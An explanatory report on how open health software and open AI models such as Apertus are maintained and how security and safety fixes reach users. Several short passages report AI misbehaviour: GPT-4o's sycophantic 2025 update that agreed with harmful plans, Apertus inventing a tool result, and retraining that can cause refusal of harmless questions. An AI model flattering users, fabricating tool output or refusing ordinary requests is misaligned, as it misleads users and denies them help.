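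More than 90 countries use DHIS2, 75 of them at national scale, according to DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025). The health programmes that rely on it reach about 3.2 billion people, or more than 40 per cent of the world's population. DHIS2 mainly adds up reports from clinics, such as weekly vaccination counts, rather than holding a record on each of these people, though some countries also use it for basic individual records. Such systems cost less to expand and maintain than those that doctors and nurses use with patients, so DHIS2's long record may make the upkeep of more complicated tools look easier than it is.

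Suppose a ministry adds a malaria vaccine to its immunisation programme. Its staff can usually create the new form and statistics through DHIS2's settings, without programming. If they get stuck, they can ask the local HISP group, which may also write an add-on app. A request goes to Oslo only when the software itself lacks something. Ministries, HISP groups and international agencies submit these requests through a public tracker, and product managers in Oslo choose among them. The developers then write and test the change and include it in a new version, usually the next yearly one. Each ministry decides when to install it.

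Oslo therefore has the final say over the shared code. Funders also have some influence, since global health institutions and development agencies have paid for most of the centre's work through grants and contracts. If a ministry's request fails, the licence lets it change its own copy, but it must reapply that change every time it installs a new version. This gives most ministries good reason to stay with the common version and argue for the changes they want.

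The Covid pandemic tested this arrangement. DHIS2 reports that 59 countries used the software in their response, for example to track cases, issue test certificates or manage vaccine deliveries, and that many adapted their existing systems within days or weeks. The centre that makes the software published this in a call for funding, so it has reason to stress successes. But a small team in Oslo could hardly have made that many local changes so quickly by itself, which suggests that local groups and ministry staff can do real technical work.

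Local capacity varies widely. Sri Lanka's Family Health Bureau runs its DHIS2 systems entirely on government money. In Uganda the ministry runs the national system, while HISP Uganda trains its staff and provides backup. In a few other countries US agencies paid for the whole core technical team, which left those systems exposed to the 2025 aid cuts. Open Data Watch, a non-profit that monitors official statistics, wants governments to create permanent posts for this work and give it its own budget line, according to DHIS2's *New report highlights urgent need to rebuild and sustain health data systems* (2025). The group also warns against using short-term consultants in place of ministry staff. After a consultant leaves, the ministry may have nobody who knows how to update the system.

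### OpenMRS: a shared core and national versions

OpenMRS has a smaller central organisation and leaves more of the work to partners. It began in 2004 as a joint project of the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research institute in Indianapolis, and Partners In Health, a Boston charity. Both needed to keep track of HIV patients in Africa. A non-profit, OpenMRS Inc., now coordinates development and looks after the shared code. Many of the programmers work for other organisations, such as charities, universities and contractors that run OpenMRS in a particular country. Volunteers and students also contribute, some of the students through Google's Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects.

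Clinics usually install the shared core as part of a distribution, which adds a selection of modules, forms and reports. Kenya has KenyaEMR and Uganda has UgandaEMR. Bahmni, which hospitals in several countries use, also includes software for laboratories and billing. If Kenya changes its HIV treatment guidelines, the KenyaEMR team can update the forms without asking anyone else. If the core has a fault, one correction can fix it for every country, but each distribution's team still has to test the correction with its own modules and pass it on to clinics.

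OpenMRS is most vulnerable to staff shortages in its core. Its partners' programmers usually work under contracts to deliver something for one ministry or funder by a set date. Reviewing other people's code or replacing an ageing component helps every distribution, so partners can free-ride, each reasonably hoping that another will do the work. Volunteers fill only part of the gap, since reviewing code for a medical system takes years of experience and a student may leave after one summer. When a partner's contract ends, the project can also lose the only person who knows a particular module well.

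Oslo can assign an employee to a dull but necessary job, but its software then depends on a single employer. OpenMRS, by contrast, has several organisations with engineers who know the code and could take over from one another.

### VistA: a steward that closed

The medical record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows what can happen when a project depends too heavily on one organisation. Doctors and programmers at the VA began building the system, later called VistA, in the late 1970s. Its code is in the public domain, and others have built on it, including Jordan's national health records programme. In 2011 the VA set up a non-profit, OSEHRA, to maintain an open version. It was supposed to test contributions from companies and volunteers and bring the good ones back into the VA's hospitals.

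In 2018 the VA signed a contract with Cerner, a commercial supplier, to replace VistA. By then OSEHRA had lost much of its purpose, and later closed. WorldVistA, an older non-profit that relies largely on volunteers, took over the public code.

The VA had to keep maintaining VistA because the replacement went slowly and most VA hospitals were still running the old system years after the contract. But outside users lost OSEHRA, the organisation that combined everyone's improvements into one tested version. Although OSEHRA was a separate legal entity, the VA had founded it, was its main sponsor, used the software more than anyone else and supplied most of the code. When the VA changed its plans, no other member was large enough to keep OSEHRA going.

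### The Apertus team

Apertus also depends on a few institutions. Its leaders are Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, professors at EPFL, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich, according to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026). For version 1.5, EPFL lists a core team of 23 people, 10 at ETH Zurich and 13 at EPFL. Another 94 people contributed, 14 from CSCS and most of the others from the two universities.

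Many of these people are not permanent staff. At least eight of the 23 core members have worked on the project as students, some while writing a thesis, and more than 30 master's students, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from various laboratories have helped. Involving them is partly deliberate. Few students elsewhere get to work on a modern language model, and *Compliant by design*, published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes Apertus as both a base for applications and a scientific project that trains specialists.

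A university expects its students to leave, and the Swiss economy gains when they take their skills to a company, but each departure makes maintenance harder. One of the project's pretraining engineers has already moved to Nvidia. The published code and training recipes help newcomers take over, but they do not cover everything that goes wrong in a large training run.

Many of the problems with version 1.5 had little to do with AI. Training on 256 of the supercomputer's nodes (each a computer with several processors) once slowed to about a tenth of its normal speed, only after a restart from a saved copy. Engineers at the centre traced the fault to a memory limit in the network software. Another problem arose when the team downloaded images from a huge number of websites, a few of which were on security blacklists, and internet providers blocked an address that Apertus shared with unrelated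 research projects. The team paused the downloads and built a filter with the centre's security staff. A group that inherited the Apertus code without these engineers would have to solve such problems alone.

The team also shares the Alps supercomputer with other scientists. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another job needed the whole machine, and Apertus could train only during free nights and weekends. This was merely inconvenient for a planned release, but it would matter more if the team had to retrain the model urgently to correct a dangerous fault.

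The Swiss AI Initiative had promised regular updates and now commits to releasing new weights at least twice a year, according to the download page for its smaller model, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. Jaggi told the Swiss IT company ti&m in an interview that the first release of 2026 would improve the existing model, and that a completely new and stronger one would follow towards the end of the year.

The team completed the first part of that plan by releasing version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, but the new model is late. In May, Schlag (2026) wrote in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that Apertus 2.0 would come "later this year" and expected it to be up to ten times larger than the first version. By September the official roadmap had moved it to 2027, Swissinfo reported. Nearly 11 months passed between the first two releases, and the team must publish new weights by late January 2027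 to keep its promise. If version 2.0 is not ready by then, the team will need to release a smaller update to version 1.5.

A delay of some months is normal in research, but the planned releases require the same people to correct the model that Apertus users already depend on and to develop new abilities, which matter more for the project's reputation. Jaggi told ti&m that the main challenge in maintaining the model is keeping up with technical progress, and he called for more international sharing of computing power. A hospital might see the main challenge differently, since it has more to gain from a model that changes little and makes fewer mistakes.

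### OLMo, EuroLLM and other open models

The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, is closer to the Oslo model. It is a research institute with its own paid staff. It has published a new generation of OLMo roughly once a year: the first in February 2024, the second that November and the third in November 2025. Its staff also maintain the tools they use to prepare data and to train and test the models.

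The EuroLLM consortium includes the University of Edinburgh, Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and the translation company Unbabel. Its members trained their models on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. The family began with small models in 2024 and now includes a 22-billion-parameter model and a version that accepts images. A consortium can draw on more languages and sources of money than a single institute, but its researchers answer to separate employers, and it has to apply for time on machines it does not control. If the partners' joint funding ends, no member has an obvious duty to maintain the models.

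In all three projects, a small group does the training, and this seems to be typical. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, run by organisations that ranged from volunteer groups to Meta and included the Allen Institute. Outsiders contributed data, tests, translations and bug reports, but they rarely took part in training, because few people have the skills and fewer have the computers. A developer at the SpeakLeash Foundation, which makes the Polish model Bielik, said that its internal team does most of the training and that Poland probably has few other experts at that level. EleutherAI has published its training software for anyone to improve, but it also receives few outside contributions.

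Interviews with 17 people cannot show how common each practice is, and Linåker and colleagues chose projects that were already popular. Less successful projects probably get even less outside help. Their review of earlier research also suggests that users of open models tend to gather around a new release and then move on to the next, a problem DHIS2 does not have. Open-source programs more often build a stable community around the same code. Changes to published models also mostly aim to improve performance, and less often to correct faults.

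Switching models every few months suits people who experiment with them, since they lose little by it. A health ministry that has tested one model against its own guidelines and trained staff to use it cannot switch that often. The other users, who would have noticed faults and shared solutions, may already have switched to other models.

### The software that runs the models

Even a well-staffed model team depends on other people to maintain the inference software that runs its weights. Two of the most common programs are Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, and vLLM, which serves a model to many users at once. Apertus 1.0 also ran on several others, including llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on ordinary laptops.

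When version 1.5 came out, the standard releases of Transformers and vLLM could not run it because they did not yet include the code for its new image and audio input. The Swiss team therefore published modified copies of both and asked the original projects to adopt the changes. Until they do, the team also has to maintain these copies. If vLLM's developers fix a security hole, for example, the Swiss team has to apply the fix to its own copy.

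Users of other software had to wait or adapt the model themselves. One of them, andreasmartin, removed the parts of the smaller model that handle images and sound and repackaged the rest as *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, using the version 1.0 format that standard programs already supported. The converted model also needs less memory. This shows how an open licence lets an outsider fill a gap. But andreasmartin is not part of the Swiss team and did not fully compare the converted model's output with the original's. Users of the conversion also depend on one person to repeat the work after the next release.

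Version 1.0 had similar trouble. The user saurluca reported in *Unable to host model with vllm* that vLLM stopped with an error because it did not recognise a setting for xIELU, an unusual formula that Apertus applies to the numbers passing through each layer. When the company OnPrem.ai compressed the smaller version 1.5 model to save memory, some of the calculations failed, and its engineers also blamed xIELU. Each unusual feature may improve a model a little, but many programs then have to support it for as long as people use the model.

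The Swiss team reduced such problems by involving users early. EPFL reports that a month before releasing version 1.5, the team let 15 organisations with about 50 engineers and experts try the weights on their own systems. They found faults that the team had missed. OnPrem.ai noticed that the larger model sometimes produced a made-up result for a tool, such as a search, instead of waiting for the real one. A wrong setting caused this, and the team could correct it without retraining. Infomaniak, a Swiss hosting company, wrote code that lets vLLM process images and sound faster. These companies earn money from running models for customers, so they had their own reasons to help. A district hospital would gain from the same work but could seldom spare an engineer to do it.

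The history of llama.cpp shows how weak the support for such software can be. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined all 7,681 changes that the project's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp so that people could run Meta's first Llama model without expensive graphics processors. By 2026 it supported 104 families of models on 17 types of hardware, and popular desktop applications such as LM Studio relied on it.

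The organisations that make the models do little of this work, at least in public. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median number of changes from the model's own maker was zero. Makers contributed 6.7 per cent of these changes, compared with 34.4 per cent from the program's core team. Another 30.2 per cent came from people whose employer Lee and colleagues could not identify, and some of them may work for model makers, so the makers' true share could be higher. Counting changes also gives a small correction the same weight as a month's work.

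The share of accepted changes made by independent contributors also fell, from about 65 per cent in the early months to about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Some individuals remain essential. The most active contributor to the code for Nvidia's processors is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on it in a personal capacity, while Nvidia's own engineers do only a small part.

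In June 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the program, with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Their money paid for development for a time but did not create an institution that could fund maintenance indefinitely. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face. The code is still open under the same licence.

Lee and colleagues see this as a form of capture. Hugging Face already influences the format people use to share open models, and it now also employs the people who decide what llama.cpp supports. One can also see the move as a rescue. An established company now pays the maintainers, and if it neglected the program, others could legally copy the code and continue. For a clinic that runs a model on its own laptop, this is probably safer than relying on a start-up without a clear source of income. But Hugging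 Face is a private company that could change its priorities, and anyone who continued the program independently would need to find engineers of similar skill.

This concentration is awkward for publicly funded models. Apertus users download the weights from Hugging Face and often run them with Transformers or llama.cpp. A single American company supports all three, although Switzerland built Apertus partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the United States require makers of large open models to supply tested code for running them, including on hardware other than Nvidia's. This rule would shift some of the work to the organisations that create it. It would help less with models that have already been released, because the code needs maintenance long after launch.

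### What carries over from software to models

Health software shows that a paid central team and strong local groups can keep a shared system going for decades. How well the same arrangement would work for an open model depends on the task.

| Task | DHIS2 or OpenMRS | An open model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of a fault | Trace it to a line of code or a setting | Compare training stages and search the data, often without a certain answer |
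| Correct it locally | Change the code or the setting | Fine-tune the model, filter its answers or change the system around it |
| Share the correction | Send the changed lines to the core team to review and include | Send examples or test results, which the core team can use in its next training run |
| Replace the central team | Hire programmers who can learn the code | Also find a large computer and people who have trained models before |

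A fault in Apertus 1.5 illustrates the first row. The model's answers sometimes name another company as its maker, especially in less common languages, a fault that version 1.0 did not have. The Swiss team searched the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that named another maker. It suspects that the fault came from training on text generated by other AI models. If DHIS2 displayed the wrong name, a programmer could search the code for it and correct it the same day. A local team that runs Apertus can usually hide the fault by putting the model's name in its standing instructions. Only more training can change the underlying behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

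Sharing corrections is also harder with models than with ordinary software. If a programmer in Kenya and another in Uganda each fix a different fault in OpenMRS, the core team can normally put both fixes into the next version. But if two ministries each fine-tune Apertus, they get two different sets of weights. Methods for combining them exist, but the result may lose part of either correction, so someone has to retest the whole model. The ministries would usually do better to send the Swiss team their training examples, if privacy rules allow, and wait for the next release.

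Most public bodies could not retrain a model like Apertus. According to EPFL, the main training runs for Apertus 1.5 took about two million hours of processor time, even though they started from the finished version 1.0. That would cost about three million dollars at the computing price that Tan, Jackson and colleagues assume, not counting salaries, later training stages or failed attempts. A ministry could hire a programmer to work on OpenMRS for a tiny fraction of that sum. Another well-equipped laboratory, such as the Allen Institute or AI Singapore, could take over Apertus, but few such laboratories exist, and each has its own models to maintain.

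The local half of the DHIS2 arrangement is easier to apply to open models. A group like HISP Uganda could test a model in Luganda, keep its collection of health guidelines current and train the staff who use it, all without a supercomputer. Apertus has a community team and companies that build on it, such as Artificialy in Ticino, but nothing comparable to HISP's 23 permanent groups in the countries where ministries have the fewest specialists. HISP took about three decades to build that network.

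## How safety fixes reach those who run a model

A fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and the maintainers of a free program or model usually cannot install it for them. DHIS2 and OpenMRS have dealt with this problem for years. Public records for some of their security flaws give the dates of the report and the fix, and show how long attackers kept trying to exploit the flaw. Open models are too new to have such records, but the Apertus team has already had to change its plan for one kind of fix.

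### From a private report to a local upgrade

Suppose a student discovers that strangers can read patient records in OpenMRS without a password. Announcing this on a public forum would alert both clinics and attackers before a fix exists. OpenMRS therefore asks people to report flaws by private email or through a confidential form on GitHub, which hosts its code. An invitation-only security group reads each report and decides how serious the flaw is.

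The group aims to resolve critical flaws within 90 days, flaws of high or medium severity within 180 days, and minor ones within a year. "Critical" usually means that an outsider could take over a server without a password or any help from a user. A team of three to five people, including a developer and a tester, can take on a case. At least two reviewers check any change to the code.

When the fix is ready, the group emails an advisory to the organisations it knows are running OpenMRS, listing the affected versions and the exact steps to take. It publishes the advisory within the next two weeks, with the timing depending on how serious the flaw is. The head start matters because the corrected code is also public, and a skilled attacker can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. But the email goes only to people on the security mailing list, which implementers join by writing to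 OpenMRS. A clinic that installed the software without telling anyone gets no head start and may never hear of the flaw.

The Oslo team handles vulnerability reports about DHIS2 in much the same way. Under its *Vulnerability Reporting & Disclosure Policy*, the team tries to reply within ten working days and asks finders to keep quiet until it considers publication safe. The policy does not cover apps other organisations have written for DHIS2, flaws in the outside components it uses, or versions no longer supported. Neither project pays for reports, although OpenMRS is starting a programme to recognise finders publicly.

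Whoever runs the system has to install the fix. For a small fix, an administrator may only have to replace a file and restart the server. For a larger one, the ministry has to test the new version on a copy of its data, check that its own forms and apps still work, tell users what has changed and choose a time when clinics can do without the system. Oslo and the OpenMRS community can't do this for the ministries because they don't run the ministries' systems.

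### Which versions of DHIS2 receive fixes

The Oslo team releases a new major version of DHIS2 once a year, usually in April or May, and supports the latest three, so each version receives security fixes for about three years. Between major versions, the team publishes minor updates and, for urgent problems, hotfixes that change as little as possible. It advises ministries to install these small updates regularly and to move to a new major version every year or two, and at least every three years.

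The team sometimes goes beyond this policy. DHIS2 released version 40 in May 2023 and planned to stop maintaining it around May 2026, shortly after version 43 appeared. In June 2026 it still announced a security hotfix for version 40.

The DHIS2 project acknowledges that some countries use versions older than the three it supports but does not say how many. An accurate count would be hard to make. Markevich (2024), speaking as the project's security lead in the talk *DHIS2*, put the number of installations in the thousands and listed "We don't know (the majority of) our users" among the threats. He also noted that most installations do not use the latest technology and that many hold high-risk data.

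Indirect evidence suggests that falling behind has long been common. In 2017 the DHIS2 team cut its major releases from four a year to three, partly because organisations were on average a few releases behind, according to *release cycle*, a message to DHIS2's developers. These organisations kept asking for fixes to the old versions they still used. The later move to one release a year gives ministries more time but also makes each upgrade larger.

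Many countries were behind on DHIS2 upgrades even when they had experts and funds to retrain staff, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Upgrading MoH DHIS2 Version*. The main problem was that they had no separate server for testing new versions, so they were afraid to touch the one in use. Some also relied on apps that had stopped working with newer versions, and could not get the original developers to update them. This is one person's account from several years ago, but it fits the Oslo team's current advice, which emphasizes planning and testing.

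Upgrading DHIS2 to a supported version can also leave a ministry running an outdated app. Oslo now updates many of the apps that come with DHIS2 separately from the core, so an administrator can install a correction to one app straight away. If the administrator later upgrades the core, however, DHIS2 keeps using the manually installed app, even when the new core includes a more recent one.

Paying a company to host the system does not remove the problem either. BAO Systems' *DHIS2 release cadence*, a notice to hosting clients, warns that the company cannot apply Oslo's security patches for those who stay on an unsupported version. Although the company has the technical skills, the client decides when to upgrade.

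In June 2026 the Oslo team built emergency fixes for versions 2.37, 2.38 and 2.39, which it no longer supported. One of the flaws scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity and could let a logged-in user see data that the system should have withheld. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55082* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the team released the fixes on 9 June and the details became public on 21 July. Ministries on these versions had six weeks to install the fixes before disclosure, while those on supported versions already had the protection.

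Version 2.37 was at least four and a half years old by then, and Oslo presumably issued fixes for it because it believed that a fair number of people still used it. The fixes were less dependable than normal releases. The DHIS2 team warned that it had not regression tested them, meaning it had not checked that everything that worked before still did. Administrators also had to install the last regular release of their version before the emergency one, so those furthest behind had the most work to do.

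### How long fixes have taken

In late 2018 OpenMRS had to fix a flaw that let an outsider take control of a server without logging in. Its severity score was 9.8 or 10 out of 10, depending on the scorer. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-19276 (GCVE-0-2018-19276)* (2019), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, dates the flaw's official reference number to 14 November 2018 and its publication to 5 February 2019. That interval of 83 days is within the 90 that OpenMRS now allows for critical flaws. The project fixed three release lines, so a clinic on an older one could be safe without moving to the newest.

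Attackers were still trying to use the flaw more than seven years later. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs decoy servers to record attacks, counted four attempts on 20 July 2026 and about three a day over the previous 90 days. These attempts suggest that an old server without the fix would not stay safe for long if connected to the internet. They do not prove that any clinic is still vulnerable, because automated attacks cost almost nothing to run.

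A fix may take less time to write than to prepare for release. Tenable (2020), the security company that reported another group of OpenMRS flaws, received draft patches on 27 January 2020. The final versions came out 69 days later, on 5 April. Until then, the project had a likely fix that ordinary clinics could not yet install.

The Log4j flaw of December 2021 shows how much faster everyone has to act once attackers know about a problem. Log4j is a free component that a great many programs, including DHIS2, use to record events. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November, and the first known attack followed on 1 December, according to a timeline by HHS, the US health department. Someone published working attack code on 9 December. By 12 December, a security company had observed about 400,000 attacks.

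The DHIS2 team told its users what to do within 24 hours of the public announcement, according to its report to OpenHIE, a community that works on connecting health information systems. As a stopgap, it first advised them to change one setting and restart the server. It soon released patched versions, including one for version 2.32, which it no longer supported. The team handled the flaw itself rather than leaving users to sort it out with the makers of Log4j, although its present reporting policy would not count a flaw in an outside component as a DHIS2 problem.

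Acting quickly meant that some of the work had to be corrected or repeated. The first notice suggested that people with a recent version of Java, the language DHIS2 uses, might not need the stopgap, and the team had to withdraw that advice. Then researchers found a second flaw in the corrected Log4j. The team doubted that it affected DHIS2 but still replaced its patches, as it explained in DHIS2's *Latest Patches for Log4j vulnerability*. Administrators who had acted promptly had to do the work again, and one user asked for a third round.

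In response to a flaw in November 2025, the DHIS2 team again planned for people who could not upgrade at once. It published two documents a week apart, each giving a different way to reduce the risk until they could. Such temporary measures are probably the most useful thing a central team can offer a ministry that needs a month to test a new version.

### Less time to install a fix

AI tools are shortening the time available to fix software flaws. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting these flaws, so that they could secure their own software. Such tools can also help maintainers of health software, but attackers' use of the same abilities weakens two assumptions behind the usual route for delivering fixes.

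Keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days works only if nobody else finds it during that time. As more people become able to search a program's code with a capable model, two of them are more likely to find the same flaw. The practice also depends on attackers needing time to turn a published fix into a working attack. A model that can compare the old code with the new may cut that time from weeks to hours.

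When defenders find flaws faster, there are also more fixes to install. If fixes come out at random times and a ministry installs them once a year, each fix waits six months on average. Installing them monthly cuts the average wait to about two weeks but requires twelve rounds of testing a year instead of one. Central teams are also small. Markevich's talk listed three security staff in a DHIS2 team of more than 110. The HISP Centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028* reports that the centre has since cut its core staff by 15 per cent, while digital threats keep growing. The centre plans to make automated attack tests routine, which should help it find flaws earlier but will not get fixes installed in district offices.

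All this applies to open models, because the programs that run them are ordinary software with the usual security flaws. The weights need other kinds of correction.

### Filters, new weights and hosted services

The people responsible for a model can put a filter around it, replace its weights, or change a hosted service that others use.

| Fix | What it can correct | What it cannot correct | Who has to act |
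|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | Known names, phrases and types of request | Missing knowledge, poor reasoning, or wording the filter does not recognise | Whoever runs each copy |
| New weights | Behaviour and knowledge inside the model | Old copies and derivatives that stay in use | Whoever runs each copy |
| Change at a hosted service | Whatever a filter, new instructions or new weights can correct | Copies that run elsewhere | The host |

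A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Like the stopgap for Log4j, it leaves the model unchanged, and maintainers can write it quickly. Suppose Apertus sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a malaria drug. A filter could block any answer that gives a dose for this drug and refer the nurse to the national guideline. But it would also block correct doses, and it might miss the dangerous advice in Chichewa or when the model writes the number as a word. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch the filter off.

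The maintainers can correct the dose itself by publishing new weights, for example after training the model on several hundred correct answers in several languages. But the training can also disrupt other behaviour. If most of the new examples advise caution, the model may start refusing to answer harmless questions about paracetamol.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it about three days later. The company admitted that the results of its pre-release checks had looked good, but that the checks had not included a specific test for flattery. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could restore the old version for everyone.

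A maintainer therefore has to repeat a wide range of tests after even a narrow correction. Swiss AI, the Apertus team's name on Hugging Face, listed about 40 text tests for version 1.5 of the model. They cover abilities such as knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and five deal with safety and bias. Another long list covers images. These tests are a good basis for comparing one release with the next, though they cannot cover every use of the model.

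### Apertus's output filter

When the Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025, it promised users a filter for personal data. A person whose details appear in the training text could ask the team to delete them. The usage policy from EPFL and ETH Zurich said the developers would regularly publish a file of hash values reflecting these requests, and strongly advised users to download and apply it every six months.

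A hash value is a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but it is hard to work backwards from the code to the text. A filter of this kind would calculate codes for the names and other details in the model's answer and remove any whose codes were on the list. The developers could tell thousands of users what to remove without publishing a list of people who wanted privacy. But "M. Rossi" and "Maria Rossi" give different codes, so the filter could miss one form of a name, and a filter that blocks one Maria Rossi also blocks others with the same name.

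In late July 2026, almost 11 months after the release, EPFL still stated on the download page for version 1 that no filter was available, while advising people to apply one every six months. The page included no explanation for the delay. The team may have received few valid requests and had little to put in the file, or it may have decided that the method would not work well enough.

The team dropped the promise for version 1.5, which has no output filter either. Instead, Swiss AI has committed to removing people's details from its training data, and it strongly advises users to install the new weights it releases every six months.

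New weights are in principle the more thorough remedy, but only training from the beginning on cleaned data would reliably remove a person's details. Version 1.5 is version 1.0 with further training, on another two trillion tokens for the larger model and four trillion for the smaller one. It may therefore retain anything version 1.0 had learned about a person, even if that person was removed from the additional data. The team also uses training methods meant to reduce memorisation of text, which should make such cases rarer.

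The new policy is also slow. If someone asks for deletion just after the team has finalised the data for a release, the next release may be six months away, and a user who follows the advice may install it up to six months after that. The person's details could stay in use for a year even if everyone follows the policy. With a gap of almost 11 months, like the one between the first two releases, it would be closer to a year and a half. European data protection law normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a deletion request. Legal experts disagree about how the law applies to model weights, but a filter could have met that sort of deadline.

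Users of version 1.0 now have to move to version 1.5 to get any correction. This is more work than applying a filter, and much more for those who have fine-tuned the old weights. The same hash file could have worked with the original model and almost every derivative, because it would have checked the answers and not the weights. Replacing the filter with new releases saved the team from maintaining a separate tool.

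To download version 1.5 from Hugging Face, people now have to share their email address and username with the team. If its privacy policy permits, the team could use these addresses to warn users more easily, much as OpenMRS uses its security mailing list. The team's list will never be complete, because the Apache licence lets anyone pass on the weights, and people who receive them this way do not have to register.

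Download figures show that the new version has users. In October 2026, Swiss AI's page on Hugging Face showed about 699,000 monthly downloads for the smaller version 1.5 model and about 8,000 for the larger one. These figures do not show how many people replaced an old copy, because an automated system can download the same file many times and the figures leave out any copy of version 1.0 that has been on an office server since 2025.

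### Derivatives and the reach of a fix

People who use Apertus unchanged can replace the old weights file with the new one, if their other software supports it. People who run a derivative would lose their own changes by doing this. Suppose a health ministry fine-tuned version 1.0 on its treatment guidelines, which altered the Swiss team's weights. When version 1.5 comes out, nearly all the original weights have changed. The ministry cannot simply add its alterations to the new weights, because those alterations were suited to the old ones.

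The ministry has to repeat its training on the new weights, which requires the examples it used the first time, the code and settings, and somebody who understands them. If its clinics have weak computers, it then has to compress or convert the result again and test it on those computers. The Swiss team helps by publishing versions of the model from several stages of its training, so the ministry can start from whichever suits it. If a contractor did the original work and didn't hand over the training examples, the ministry may have to start from scratch.

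The computing may be the cheapest part. A small fine-tuning run that takes 200 hours of processor time at 1.50 dollars an hour costs 300 dollars. If two clinicians then each check 500 answers, at three minutes an answer, they need 50 hours in total. With two new versions a year, they would have to repeat this every six months. They would also have to correct the examples whenever a guideline changes.

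Delays also accumulate when one derivative builds on another. A hospital that adapts a model from MeditronFO, EPFL's clinical project, has to wait for the Apertus team to correct the weights and then for the MeditronFO team to repeat its training before it can adapt the corrected model. If either team skips a release, the hospital has no corrected model to adapt.

Suppose 100 organisations use an open model. Thirty use it through a hosted service, 40 run unmodified copies and 30 run derivatives. If the host installs a safety fix at once, half of those with unmodified copies update, and one in five of those with derivatives repeats the training, the fix reaches 56 of the 100 organisations. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any open model.

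| How the organisation uses the model | Number | Share that gets the fix | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Unmodified copy | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Derivative | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 56 |

The fix reaches 56 organisations and misses 44, more than half of which run derivatives. If every organisation with an unmodified copy updated, the number reached would rise to 76. Doubling the share of rebuilt derivatives would raise it only to 62. Reminders and simple installation tools would therefore do more good at first than help with retraining.

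If each organisation on the hosted service has 1,000 users and each of the others has 100, the fix reaches about 88 per cent of users, a different figure from the share of organisations it reaches. That would be a very good result for a homework chatbot. But in health or government, organisations that run their own copies often do so because their data are too sensitive to send elsewhere, as in Ticino. The remaining 12 per cent of users could well include most of the cases in which a fault does serious harm.

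### Public AI's hosting service

The more organisations use a hosted service, the more of them a single correction reaches. The main public service hosting Apertus outside Switzerland is the Public AI Inference Utility. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it is the model's official international host and was running version 1.5 on the day of its release, 24 July 2026. Anyone can chat with the smaller model without an account, and developers can connect their own applications to the service.

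On that day, people who wanted to run version 1.5 themselves still had to install the Swiss team's modified software, while users of the hosted chat had to do nothing. If testers found a serious fault, Public AI could add a filter, change the model's standing instructions or go back to version 1.0, and any of these changes would apply to all its users.

That power can cause problems for developers who build on the service, because an application that worked well with one version may behave differently with the next. The developer may learn of the change from a user's complaint. A host can reduce the problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a few months, as many commercial providers do. But this takes more machines, and anyone who delays switching is still exposed to the old version's faults.

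Public AI relies on computing that its partners donate, which has so far been enough to offer Apertus free of charge. However, a partner may need its machines back, or have none to spare when demand rises. The service would then have to limit its users or become slower, and some users would probably switch to their own copies of the model, which Public AI could not correct. An organisation that depends on the service for something important would be wise to keep a tested copy of the weights in reserve and update it.

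### Checking an updated clinical model

Clinics have good reason to be slow in adopting new weights. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 100 questions from its own wards, and the old version answers 90 correctly and the new one 93. The new version may have corrected seven old mistakes and made four new ones. If the new mistakes are in doses for children, the hospital is better off with the old version until someone fixes them. It can find this out only by comparing the two versions question by question.

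The general tests that a model's makers run cannot replace this comparison. The list for Apertus 1.5 includes four sets of questions about medical images, which give some idea of its abilities in that field. None of these tests can show whether the model follows a particular country's malaria guideline, or how it behaves with the documents and instructions that one hospital has added. An earlier study of the hospital's system cannot replace it either, because the results apply to the version the researchers tested.

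Regulators have had to find a way to let medical AI improve without a full review of each change. In the United States, Congress in 2022 authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI products in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan together with its application. The plan has three parts:

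- a description of the changes that the manufacturer expects to make;
- a protocol for each change, with the data it will use, the tests it will run and the results that the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the product's intended use stays the same. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a new version that fails a test.

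Suppose a company sells American hospitals a tool, built on Apertus 1.0, that spots urgent findings in radiology reports. Its plan could cover further training on reports from more hospitals, on the condition that the new version misses no more urgent findings than the old one. A switch to Apertus 1.5 would be harder to plan for, because the company does not decide how the Swiss team trains the model and could not have described the result in advance. The plan could perhaps cover a new base model if its tests were strict enough, but the FDA might well ask for a new application.

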